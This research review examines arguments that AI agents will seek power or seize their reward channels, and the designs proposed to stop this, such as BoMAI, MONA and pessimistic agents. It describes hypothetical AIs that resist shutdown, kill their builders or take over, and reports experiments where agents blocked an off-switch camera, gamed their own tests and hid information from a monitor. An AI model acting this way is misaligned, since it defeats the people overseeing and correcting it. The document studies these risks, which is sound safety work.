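An AI could seek power without caring about reward. According to an older and more general argument, almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Both it and the agent with the camera could end up taking the world's energy. But the arguments about them have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

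### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AIs will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a robot that wants only to play chess. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it couldn't play chess while unplugged. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because more energy and computing power help with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that if the robot expected its builder to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill the builder, because nothing in its simple chess goal counts against murder.

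Like the chess agent that leaves its own code alone, the robot would protect its goal. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might, for example, add a desire for revenge to its goals and show other agents that it had done so, because a threat it wants to carry out is a better deterrent.

Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He claims that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His paperclip maximizer has reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that it could make into paperclips. The paperclips stand in for any goal that leaves out what people care about, and Bostrom doesn't predict that anyone will build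 this particular machine.

Omohundro treats wireheading as a flaw that depends on how designers write the goal. A chess robot whose goal is to raise its win counter can change the number without playing, but doing so gains nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games. In his 2008 paper, he predicts that almost all advanced systems will protect the way they measure success from corruption.

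In the talk, Omohundro only compares the robot that inflates its register to a rat pressing a lever, but his argument about drives also applies to the robot. It needs electricity to keep the number in memory, and more memory to store a bigger one. The general argument therefore already implies that a wireheading agent with a long horizon would protect itself. The reward-seizure argument adds a reason to expect a particular goal.

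### The premises compared

| | General power-seeking argument | Reward-seizure argument |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the goal come from? | Designers write it or training produces it; the argument doesn't depend on which | The agent infers it from how its rewards arrive |
| Must the designer have made a mistake in specifying it? | Yes, or training must have produced the wrong goal | No, the reward can be accurate every time |
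| Can we predict the final aim? | No, only intermediate aims such as survival | Yes, except for the exact point in the reward channel |
| What does the agent want from people? | Their resources, and no interference with it or its goal | Their resources, and no interruption of its reward |
| What would satisfy it? | For a paperclip maximizer, nothing while usable matter remains | Maximum reward that nothing could ever interrupt |

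Power is useful for good goals as well as bad ones. As the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to put itself in a better position to do so. Anyone who makes the general argument therefore has to explain why developers would build agents with goals bad enough to make their power dangerous.

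Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate: that power might help with most goals, that agents might therefore pursue it, and that they might pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives himself as an example of why the first claim doesn't establish the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *AI prediction case study 5* similarly uses humans as possible counterexamples to Omohundro, since people are intelligent and have goals but are not expected utility maximizers.

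### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the intuition about "most goals" with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their main example, an agent can shut down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it can never go back. Each room has two places. The agent can stay for good in either place in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to keep leaving the other.

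They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 0.5, because it stays in one state, whose reward averages 0.5. An agent in the right-hand room has a power of about 0.67, the average of the larger of two random rewards. A very patient agent in the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58 if it starts in the state where it can stay.

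Turner and colleagues shuffle which states get which rewards to work out what "most" goals favor. A simplified version of their example counts only the four states where the agent can stay for good: shutdown, one state on the left and two on the right. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown in the other 18. With 1,000 such states, it should avoid shutdown in 99.9 percent of the arrangements.

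The theorem generalizes this counting. Whatever reward function one starts with, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it, provided the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can reach at least one other place to stay. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for every discount factor, but it requires that one option's possible futures contain a matching copy of the other's.

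The proof covers agents that act perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. It doesn't assume that any particular goal is likely, but its claim about "most" goals counts every arrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real goals aren't spread this evenly, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

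Thorstad's main objection is to judging how likely a preference is by counting the ways values could be assigned to outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these two outcomes gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates many more assignments that favor crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

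He also describes a trick he calls Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers can remove the danger this easily, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the original result about shutdown.

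This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still shows that many possible goals conflict with shutdown, which matters if designers have little control over which goal they get. How much control they have depends on training, which the theorem doesn't model. Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, later added a warning to *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, his account of this work. In the warning, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals.

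### One goal instead of most goals

The reward-seizure argument doesn't need a claim about most goals because it concerns a single reward function, which gives 1 when the camera reads a 1 and 0 after shutdown. What the agent would favor under the theorem's shuffled versions of that function is therefore irrelevant. Dreamland's size wouldn't matter to this agent. Even a small Dreamland would attract it if it expected maximum reward there and no one could ever interrupt it.

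Thorstad's bank example is also weaker against a pure reward maximizer. He has scruples because he values several things, but this agent values only reward. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model won't interpret instructions so crudely. But the agent with the camera could understand exactly what its developers wanted and still choose its actions to maximize the number it receives.

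Turner accepts the conclusion for an ideal reward maximizer. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. He doubts this matters in practice, because he doesn't expect training to produce agents whose main aim is reward.

So the reward-seizure argument fails if its premise about what the agent wants is false, however capable the agent is. But someone who makes the general argument can be wrong about paperclips, chess and reward and still be right that some other goal will lead an AI to seek power.

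### Taking the button without wanting it pressed

Turner's essay describes a person training an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button that reinforces what it just did. The AI comes to care about clean rooms, and later works out what the button does. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons, and the rooms would stay dirty.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, adds in a footnote that the AI would probably still want to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the AI would be protecting its goals. An observer would see the AI take the button whether it was seeking power or reward.

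What the AI did next would be better evidence of its goal. A reward maximizer would keep the button pressed. The cleaning AI might lock the button away or smash it, which a reward maximizer would do only by mistake. Pressing the button wouldn't by itself prove that the AI was a reward maximizer, because the cleaning AI might press it each time it put away some trash, to strengthen the values it already had.

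Developers could test whether an AI wants reward or a clean room before it takes the reward button. They could offer it a choice between reward without a clean room and a clean room without reward, which is close to the test Turner uses to define a reward optimizer. They could also keep pressing the button but stop using it to update the AI. A cleaning AI would then have less reason to take the button, if it believed the updates had stopped for good, while a reward maximizer would want it as much as before.

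Both tests work poorly on an AI that knows about them. During training, the cleaning AI also has a reason to earn high reward, since a low score might lead developers to change its values. A reward maximizer could pretend to love clean rooms. There are also other possible motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking AIs plausible should also take seriously a wider group of "fitness-seekers", whose risks differ.

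An AI's motive for taking the button matters a lot before it does so, because different motives call for different remedies. A credible promise to stop updating the AI might calm the cleaning AI, but it wouldn't address a reward maximizer's fear of losing its reward. An offer of more button presses might win over a reward maximizer, but the cleaning AI would see the presses as a threat to its values. Once an AI has taken the button and can defend it, the motive makes little difference to the people who can no longer correct it.

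### An agent with a known price

A reward maximizer might be easier to deal with than a paperclip maximizer, because developers know it wants reward and can easily supply it. A paperclip maximizer's aim is just as clear, but it is hard to satisfy with a deal. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. If people offered the machine all of it for a century, it could make about $2 \times 10^{17}$ one-gram paperclips, but the Earth contains roughly 10 billion times as much iron. A machine that valued every paperclip equally, however long it had to wait, would rather try to take over the planet than accept the offer if its chance of success were above about one in 10 billion.

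People can offer a reward maximizer the highest possible reward at every step, so it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep giving it that reward. It would need much better odds of success than a paperclip maximizer would.

Promising the agent reward for cooperating works only while people control the reward. Once the agent is more confident that it can seize the reward channel than that people will keep their promise, the same promise is no longer enough. The limit on reward that makes the agent easy to satisfy also prevents people from offering more, so they can only make their promise more believable or the takeover harder.

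The agent would also work for anyone else who could give it reward. It would obey a thief who stole the button, or a government that took over the company, just as it obeyed the developers. A paperclip maximizer would also work for other people, but only if doing so led to more paperclips.

Omohundro's example of revenge suggests another kind of bargain. An agent that can rewrite its own goals could bind itself to a promise by adding a desire to keep it before becoming strong enough to break it. A reward maximizer might agree to this if it expected more reward from the deal than from refusing. But people would have to check that the desire had been added and that the agent couldn't remove it later. If they could inspect an agent's goals that well, they could also have told the reward maximizer from the cleaning AI before either one reached for the button.

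## Agents designed so that a premise fails

The reward-seizure argument is about an agent that has to learn what its reward depends on, experiments to find out, and plans far enough ahead for control of the reward to be worthwhile. Developers could build agents that lack one of these features. Researchers have designed several such agents, and Cohen and Hutter helped design two of them before they published the argument in 2022.

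A chess program is a simple example of such an agent. Its programmers give it the rules and tell it which positions count as wins, so it never has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It plans by searching through board positions, which don't include any computer it could tamper with. But programmers can build such an agent only when they can write down the rules of its world, and they can't do that for most of the work people want from AI.

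### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent for open-ended work. It shares a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.

The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The door opens only after that. An operator has to come back to start a new episode, which locks the door again. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever.

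The agent chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones. It might see exactly how the operator could help it take over the world, but the operator would have to leave the room first, and by then the agent would already have all its reward for that episode. Assumption 5, that an agent with enough possible actions could probably take control, fails because nothing this agent does can affect the outside world until the episode is over.

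The design needs both the sealed room and the short horizon. An agent with short episodes and an internet connection might seize its reward within a single episode if it worked fast enough. An agent in a sealed room that also cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to go out and arrange better rewards for next time.

BoMAI could still wirehead inside the room by talking the operator into typing 1 at every step. It would have no reason to protect this arrangement after the episode, or to stop people from switching it off between episodes. It comes close to the harmless wirehead of the self-limiting view because its designers limited how far ahead it looks and what it can reach.

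The agent learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. The agent is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn a lot, and it does so with a probability that falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than people, because it would draw every conclusion its observations support, but they call this speculation.

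### Why BoMAI ignores the outside world

The agent has to learn that outside events don't affect its reward, but it might instead adopt the memory-cell version of the proximal model, in which its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing. It could then trick the operator into starting a process outside that changes the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to different models of the world before it has seen anything. Each model is a program, as in AIXI. While it predicts what happens during an episode, the program can use only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory to update its picture of the outside world. The prior penalizes programs that need many cells during an episode:

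$$\text{prior weight} \propto b^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Under the intended model, the program can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode, because nothing outside can affect the rewards. It can work out the consequences of the operator's departure later. Under the memory-cell model, the reward depends on what people do after the door opens. The program has to output that reward during the episode, so it must first use its limited memory to predict what those people will do.

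Suppose this takes 100 extra cells and the two programs are otherwise equally likely. With $b = 0.9$, the memory-cell model gets about 1/38,000 of the intended model's weight. With $b = 0.5$, it gets less than $1/10^{30}$. The agent's experience can't change this ratio, since both models fit it equally well.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks the most probable model and plans with it. A model is *benign* if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. The safety theorem concerns what happens as the designers make the memory penalty more severe:

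$$\lim_{b \to 0} \Pr\big[\text{from some episode on, the agent's model is always benign}\big] = 1$$

Designers can therefore bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign models as close to 1 as they like. The proof combines three claims:

- The agent's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its own behavior almost perfectly.
- With a severe enough penalty, that model probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs.
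- Any model that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than that.

A model that isn't benign can't satisfy all three conditions. Cohen and colleagues can prove the first two if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but they assume the third.

Cohen and colleagues offer a little evidence for the assumption from the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Good agents tended to use wider neural networks in environments with more variables. One network had a width of 20 for a two-variable environment, and another had a width of 1,600 for a 24-variable environment. But a different 24-variable environment needed a width of only 400, and none of these comparisons is between the same room with and without an outside world. They claim only to have shown that researchers can test the assumption. It might fail if a crude model saved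 memory by getting the outside world wrong, yet still predicted every episode correctly.

The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes the agent needs. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. The mentor could teach it this deliberately. This is plausible, but operators who wanted help with cancer research would have to tell the agent a lot about the outside world.

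### What the room costs

Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable building, which they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup, including the operator. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

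The larger drawback is that the design limits what the agent can do. It can't run a factory or test a drug, and it earns reward only for work that the operator can judge before leaving the room. No computer could run the full design, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. A severe memory penalty could also slow the agent's learning by making it favor models that are too simple.

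The agent also has a reason to give advice that is convincing but wrong. Because it is indifferent to the outside world, it has no wish to rule it, but it also has no reason to care whether a medicine it recommends kills the people who take it. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. If a proposal was faulty, operators could get another and ask the agent in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal. But this relies on people noticing mistakes while they can still undo them.

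The same indifference would let the agent threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing. This is a good answer to an open threat, but it doesn't help an operator who follows harmful instructions without realizing they are harmful.

### One step at a time

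*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short horizon but does not use the room. It presents Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to reward later. MONA strengthens an action based only on the reward at that step and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in future. The training signal for step $i$ is $r_i + A_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $A_i$ is the overseer's approval, instead of the usual discounted sum of rewards.

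The overseer has to predict whether the action will help, without looking at its results. If an action sets up tampering three steps later, the reward from the tampering doesn't reinforce that action, even if the overseer would never have noticed the tampering. The premise that fails is that the agent's training favors actions for the future reward they bring.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can push a block into the camera's line of sight and then get both blocks into the hole. Without discounting, this increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

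In this experiment, the reward comes from the blocks, and obstructing the camera only keeps the episode going. The camera therefore works as an off switch, which makes the experiment a small-scale example of reward seizure.

Agents with long horizons blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and finished. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, it succeeded at some horizon without blocking the camera.

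This is good evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive to disable an off switch. It is weaker evidence that MONA would work when nobody knows the right solution, because the approval scores came from a policy that already did the task as intended.

In the other two environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and each task had two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

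In the other environment, the model summarized a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

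The hidden code came back when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model complete the task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model in training learned to write summaries that nudged the copy towards the right answer. An overseer who rewards what works, instead of what looks sensible in advance, can bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve.

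MONA can still produce an agent better than its overseer. If the approval is an expert's own expected future reward, perfect training gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. But the agent is unlikely to learn plans whose value no overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the loss in performance is hard to justify while the possible harm is limited.

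It also leaves some risks. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it can cheat within that step, for example by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers would have to make each step too small for the agent to do serious harm. A model might also have aims that extend beyond a step, even though its training never rewarded them.

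### Expecting the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different approach. Their agent can care about the distant future, but it judges every plan by the worst result it considers plausible. An agent that is 95 percent pessimistic takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until together they make up more than 95 percent of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among those models:

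$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{plausible models}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$. The agent hands a decision to a human mentor when the mentor might do clearly better than the agent's worst-case estimate, or when every option has a worst case of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while asking for help less and less often.

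They use wireheading as an example. Operators in Oxford type rewards on a keyboard, and the agent has two plausible models. On one, its reward is the number typed. On the other, its reward is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard as an experiment, to see which model is right. The pessimistic agent notices that the operators would hate this, so the second model predicts a low reward. With invented numbers, its options look like this:

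| Plan | If reward follows the keyboard | If reward follows satisfaction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take over the keyboard | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Assumption 2, that the agent learns rationally, fails for the pessimistic agent. This agent keeps working as long as the satisfaction model is among those it considers. An agent that maximized expected reward would instead take over the keyboard once it was about 58 percent sure of the keyboard model, even without counting what it might learn.

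A single typing mistake could defeat the protection in this example. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two models are equally likely, and then an obviously unhappy operator types 0.9 by mistake. If that entry is 20 times as likely under the keyboard model as under the satisfaction model, the agent becomes just over 95 percent sure of the keyboard model. An agent that is 95 percent pessimistic would then drop the satisfaction model and take over the keyboard.

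A more pessimistic agent has another reason to hold back. It could also consider a model on which the reward follows the keyboard until the agent seizes it, and is 0 forever after. The typing mistake is no evidence against this model, and nothing else can be until the agent tries. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem uses such models to cover any event $E$ that has never happened before, provided a program can check for it efficiently enough:

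$$\Pr[\text{the agent is the first to cause } E] \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the agent's pessimism, $w(\mu)$ is the probability it first gave to the true model of the world, and $c_E$ is how likely it thought the model with the disaster was compared with the true one. Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but the mentor could still cause $E$, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to.

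The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 1 percent and $c_E$ is 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. With $\beta = 0.95$, the upper limit on the risk is far above 1, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help by making the agent more confident in the true model.

Pessimism that strong would discourage useful new ideas as well as dangerous ones, because curing a disease for the first time is also unprecedented. The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to outperform people modestly on complex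 tasks, but they haven't proved this. No computer could run the general version of the agent. They also describe the wireheading example as an informal argument that needs more rigor.

### Staying close to what people do

An AI that imitates people isn't trying to maximize reward, so it has no reward to protect. But it lacks the abilities developers want from a planning agent.

A *quantilizer*, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, violates the premise that an agent always chooses the best plan it can find. To do somewhat better than the people it learns from, it might rank the actions a person could take by expected reward and choose at random from the best 1 percent, weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. If a person would seize the reward channel once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000, whereas a maximizer would do so whenever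 it expected that to bring the most reward. A smaller percentage makes the agent more capable and less safe, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right percentage is hard to choose.

Many developers use a looser form of imitation: they penalize a system for straying from behavior copied from people. Farquhar and colleagues object that how far a system strays isn't directly related to how dangerous its actions are.

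Cohen, Hutter and two co-authors identified another problem in 2024. A good imitator can't predict with confidence what a person would do in a situation unlike any in its training data, so it gives some probability to many strange actions. An agent trained for reward could steer into such a situation and then behave strangely with little penalty. The usual penalty is about 2.3 units for an action the imitator would take one time in ten, and about 21 for one it would take once in a billion. The penalty is therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want the agent to be careful.

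### An AI that only answers questions

In the 2025 paper where they compare training an AI to training a bear, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also propose that developers build an AI with no goals in the world, which they call a Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could use it for research, or to check other AIs by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

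A Scientist AI would be designed to describe the world accurately, without choosing its answers to influence what people do. The argument's premise that the AI is an agent would then fail. It is an open question whether training can reliably produce such a system, since an AI that predicts people well could also predict how its answers would influence them.

The commercial objection is that customers want systems that act. Someone who wants software written or a trip booked would rather pay for the finished job than for a list of probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that leading companies are increasingly focused on agents. Using a Scientist AI to check those agents partly answers the objection, because customers could keep their agents. But the Scientist AI would have to be as good at recognizing harmful plans as the agents are at devising them, and each check would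 add cost and delay.

A customer could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would most increase profit and carries out the answer. If the program instead queried it for how to get the highest number into a reward register and keep it there, an accurate answer might describe how to seize the register and stop people from taking it back. The program would carry out that answer even though a person who read it might refuse to.

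## The trained agent that never comes to want reward

BoMAI, MONA and the pessimistic agent are each designed to break a premise of the reward-seizure argument. Alex Turner thinks one premise usually fails even without such a design. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a network with reward doesn't normally produce an agent whose main aim is reward. If he is right, most trained agents would neither idle at maximum reward nor fight to keep it, because reward wouldn't be their main aim.

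Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Someone who loves pizza and someone who loves the reward signal that pizza triggers in the brain will both go to the pizzeria. Only the second would stay at home if they could take a pill that triggered the same signal. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it even if nothing in its network represents reward.

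### One update to a robot's policy

Turner's argument starts from how training changes a network. In *policy-gradient* methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, the agent acts, receives a reward, and a training program then adjusts the network's weights. The simplest version of the rule is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for what the agent observed and $a$ for the action it took. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more likely given $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward $r$ only multiplies the change, so a bigger reward makes the change bigger and a negative reward reverses it.

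Suppose a robot sees some trash and can pick it up, wander off or press a button that delivers reward. Picking up the trash earns 1, wandering off earns 0 and pressing the button would earn 10. For simplicity, the policy has one weight per action and $\alpha = 1$. The table shows what a single update does after each possible action.

| Action | Chance before the update | After picking up trash (reward 1) | After pressing the button (reward 10) |
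|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up trash | 50% | 73% | 0.02% |
| Wander off | 49.9% | 27% | 0.02% |
| Press the button | 0.1% | 0.09% | 99.97% |

If the robot picks up the trash, the 10 it could have had from pressing the button doesn't affect the training update, which slightly lowers the chance that it will press the button. The policy turns a camera image into three probabilities and doesn't take the reward of 1 as an input. The training program could delete that number after the update, and the robot would still pick up more trash than before.

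A large network has billions of weights instead of three, but the reward enters in the same way. Turner expects training to build up parts such as a trash detector and a gripping routine, because these led to the rewarded actions. He originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which shapes the network's computations less directly.

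Many versions of PPO also train a second network to predict future reward, and this network sometimes shares layers with the policy. Such a system does contain a representation of reward. But the training program uses the prediction to calculate updates, and the policy doesn't have to use it when choosing an action.

### The button nobody pressed

The last column of the table is a problem for Turner because one accidental press makes the robot almost certain to press the button again. If its chance of pressing stayed at 1 in 1,000 on each try, it would have a 63 percent chance of pressing at least once in 1,000 tries. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from small children.

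Most tampering would also be harder to stumble on than a button. If tampering took ten particular actions in a row, and a robot acting at random had a 1 percent chance of taking each one, it would succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

Even an accidental press would by itself create only a habit of pressing the button. A robot with just that habit wouldn't lock the door to guard its reward, and it might go on pressing after someone had cut the wire. It would be close to the harmless wirehead of the self-limiting view. To become the agent that the reward-seizure argument describes, it would also have to predict threats to its reward and choose actions that prevented them.

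A capable AI might work out that it could tamper with its reward, rather than discover this by accident. Its response would then depend on what it already valued. Turner thinks most goals would give it a reason not to wirehead, just as the cleaning AI would leave the button alone to protect its values.

Turner's view seems to conflict with some textbook theorems, which show that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the ones that lead to it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away, then with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth about 366 now. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth only 100, so the algorithm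 would send the agent across the world to take the drug.

But value iteration needs a complete model of the world, and the theorems about learning by trial and error generally require the agent to keep trying every action. In the real world, an agent that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that these theorems don't apply to a general-purpose agent "even in spirit". That goes too far for an agent that learns to predict the world well, since it could infer much of the model without trying everything. For example, it could work out that the drug would be rewarding without taking it.

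### How reward differs from a blue wall

The update rule shows that training can work without reward becoming the agent's goal, but it doesn't rule out reward becoming the goal, and Turner describes how that could happen. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led to eating it. After enough meals, the person may start to choose things because they are rewarding. Turner claims this can happen only if an agent is already thinking about reward, and he sees no reason to expect that early in training.

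He makes the point with a robot that puts trash away in a blue room. The robot could learn to act because its actions lead to reward, but it could just as well learn to act because they lead to the wall being blue. He asks why anyone would single out the first possibility.

One answer is that if developers train the robot in rooms of many colors, an interest in blue walls stops helping, while an interest in reward helps in every room. An interest in putting trash away also helps in every room, but if they also train the system to solve mazes and write sonnets, that interest helps with only a small part of its training. Turner acknowledges that broad training might strengthen reward-focused thinking across many tasks while strengthening each task-specific habit only within its own task. He adds that such training also favors agents that simply do the rewarded activities, so it doesn't guarantee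 a reward optimizer.

He uses the same reasoning to answer people who say that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for agents that reach red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their aim.

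On Hear This Idea, Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, which offer some men far more children than they could have otherwise. Evolution can test a new trait only through the number of offspring people actually have. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, test a policy there and correct it in advance. Turner's point still holds in principle, since selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. But if Cohen is right, the human example becomes a worse guide as training algorithms improve.

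In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns what to do without learning a separate model that predicts the results. Suppose the trash robot does learn such a model. It sees its developer press the button, notices that its reward jumps to 10, and predicts the same if it presses the button itself. If it picks whichever action has the highest predicted reward, then reward guides its decisions as well as its training, and it will press the button the first time it can.

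People disagree about how many systems resemble this second robot. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on a forum, the pseudonymous writer Gwern told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The poster asks for proofs, or at least experiments, showing how broad that range is. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Turner's note covers. But a policy-gradient update could also strengthen internal planning if planning earned reward, so knowing which algorithm trained a network isn't enough to tell what the network ends up doing.

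### Fifty plays of an unfamiliar game

Cohen's main reply is that the agent in his example, which gets 50 plays of each unfamiliar video game, can't do well if it ignores the score.

Suppose a simple game has ten objects and lasts 50 plays, with one touch per play. One object, chosen at random at the start of each game, scores a point whenever the agent touches it. An agent that always touches its favorite object picks the right one in one game out of ten, so it averages 5 points per game. An agent that tries the objects in turn until it scores, and then sticks with the winner, averages 45.5. Training on many such games would strongly favor the second agent.

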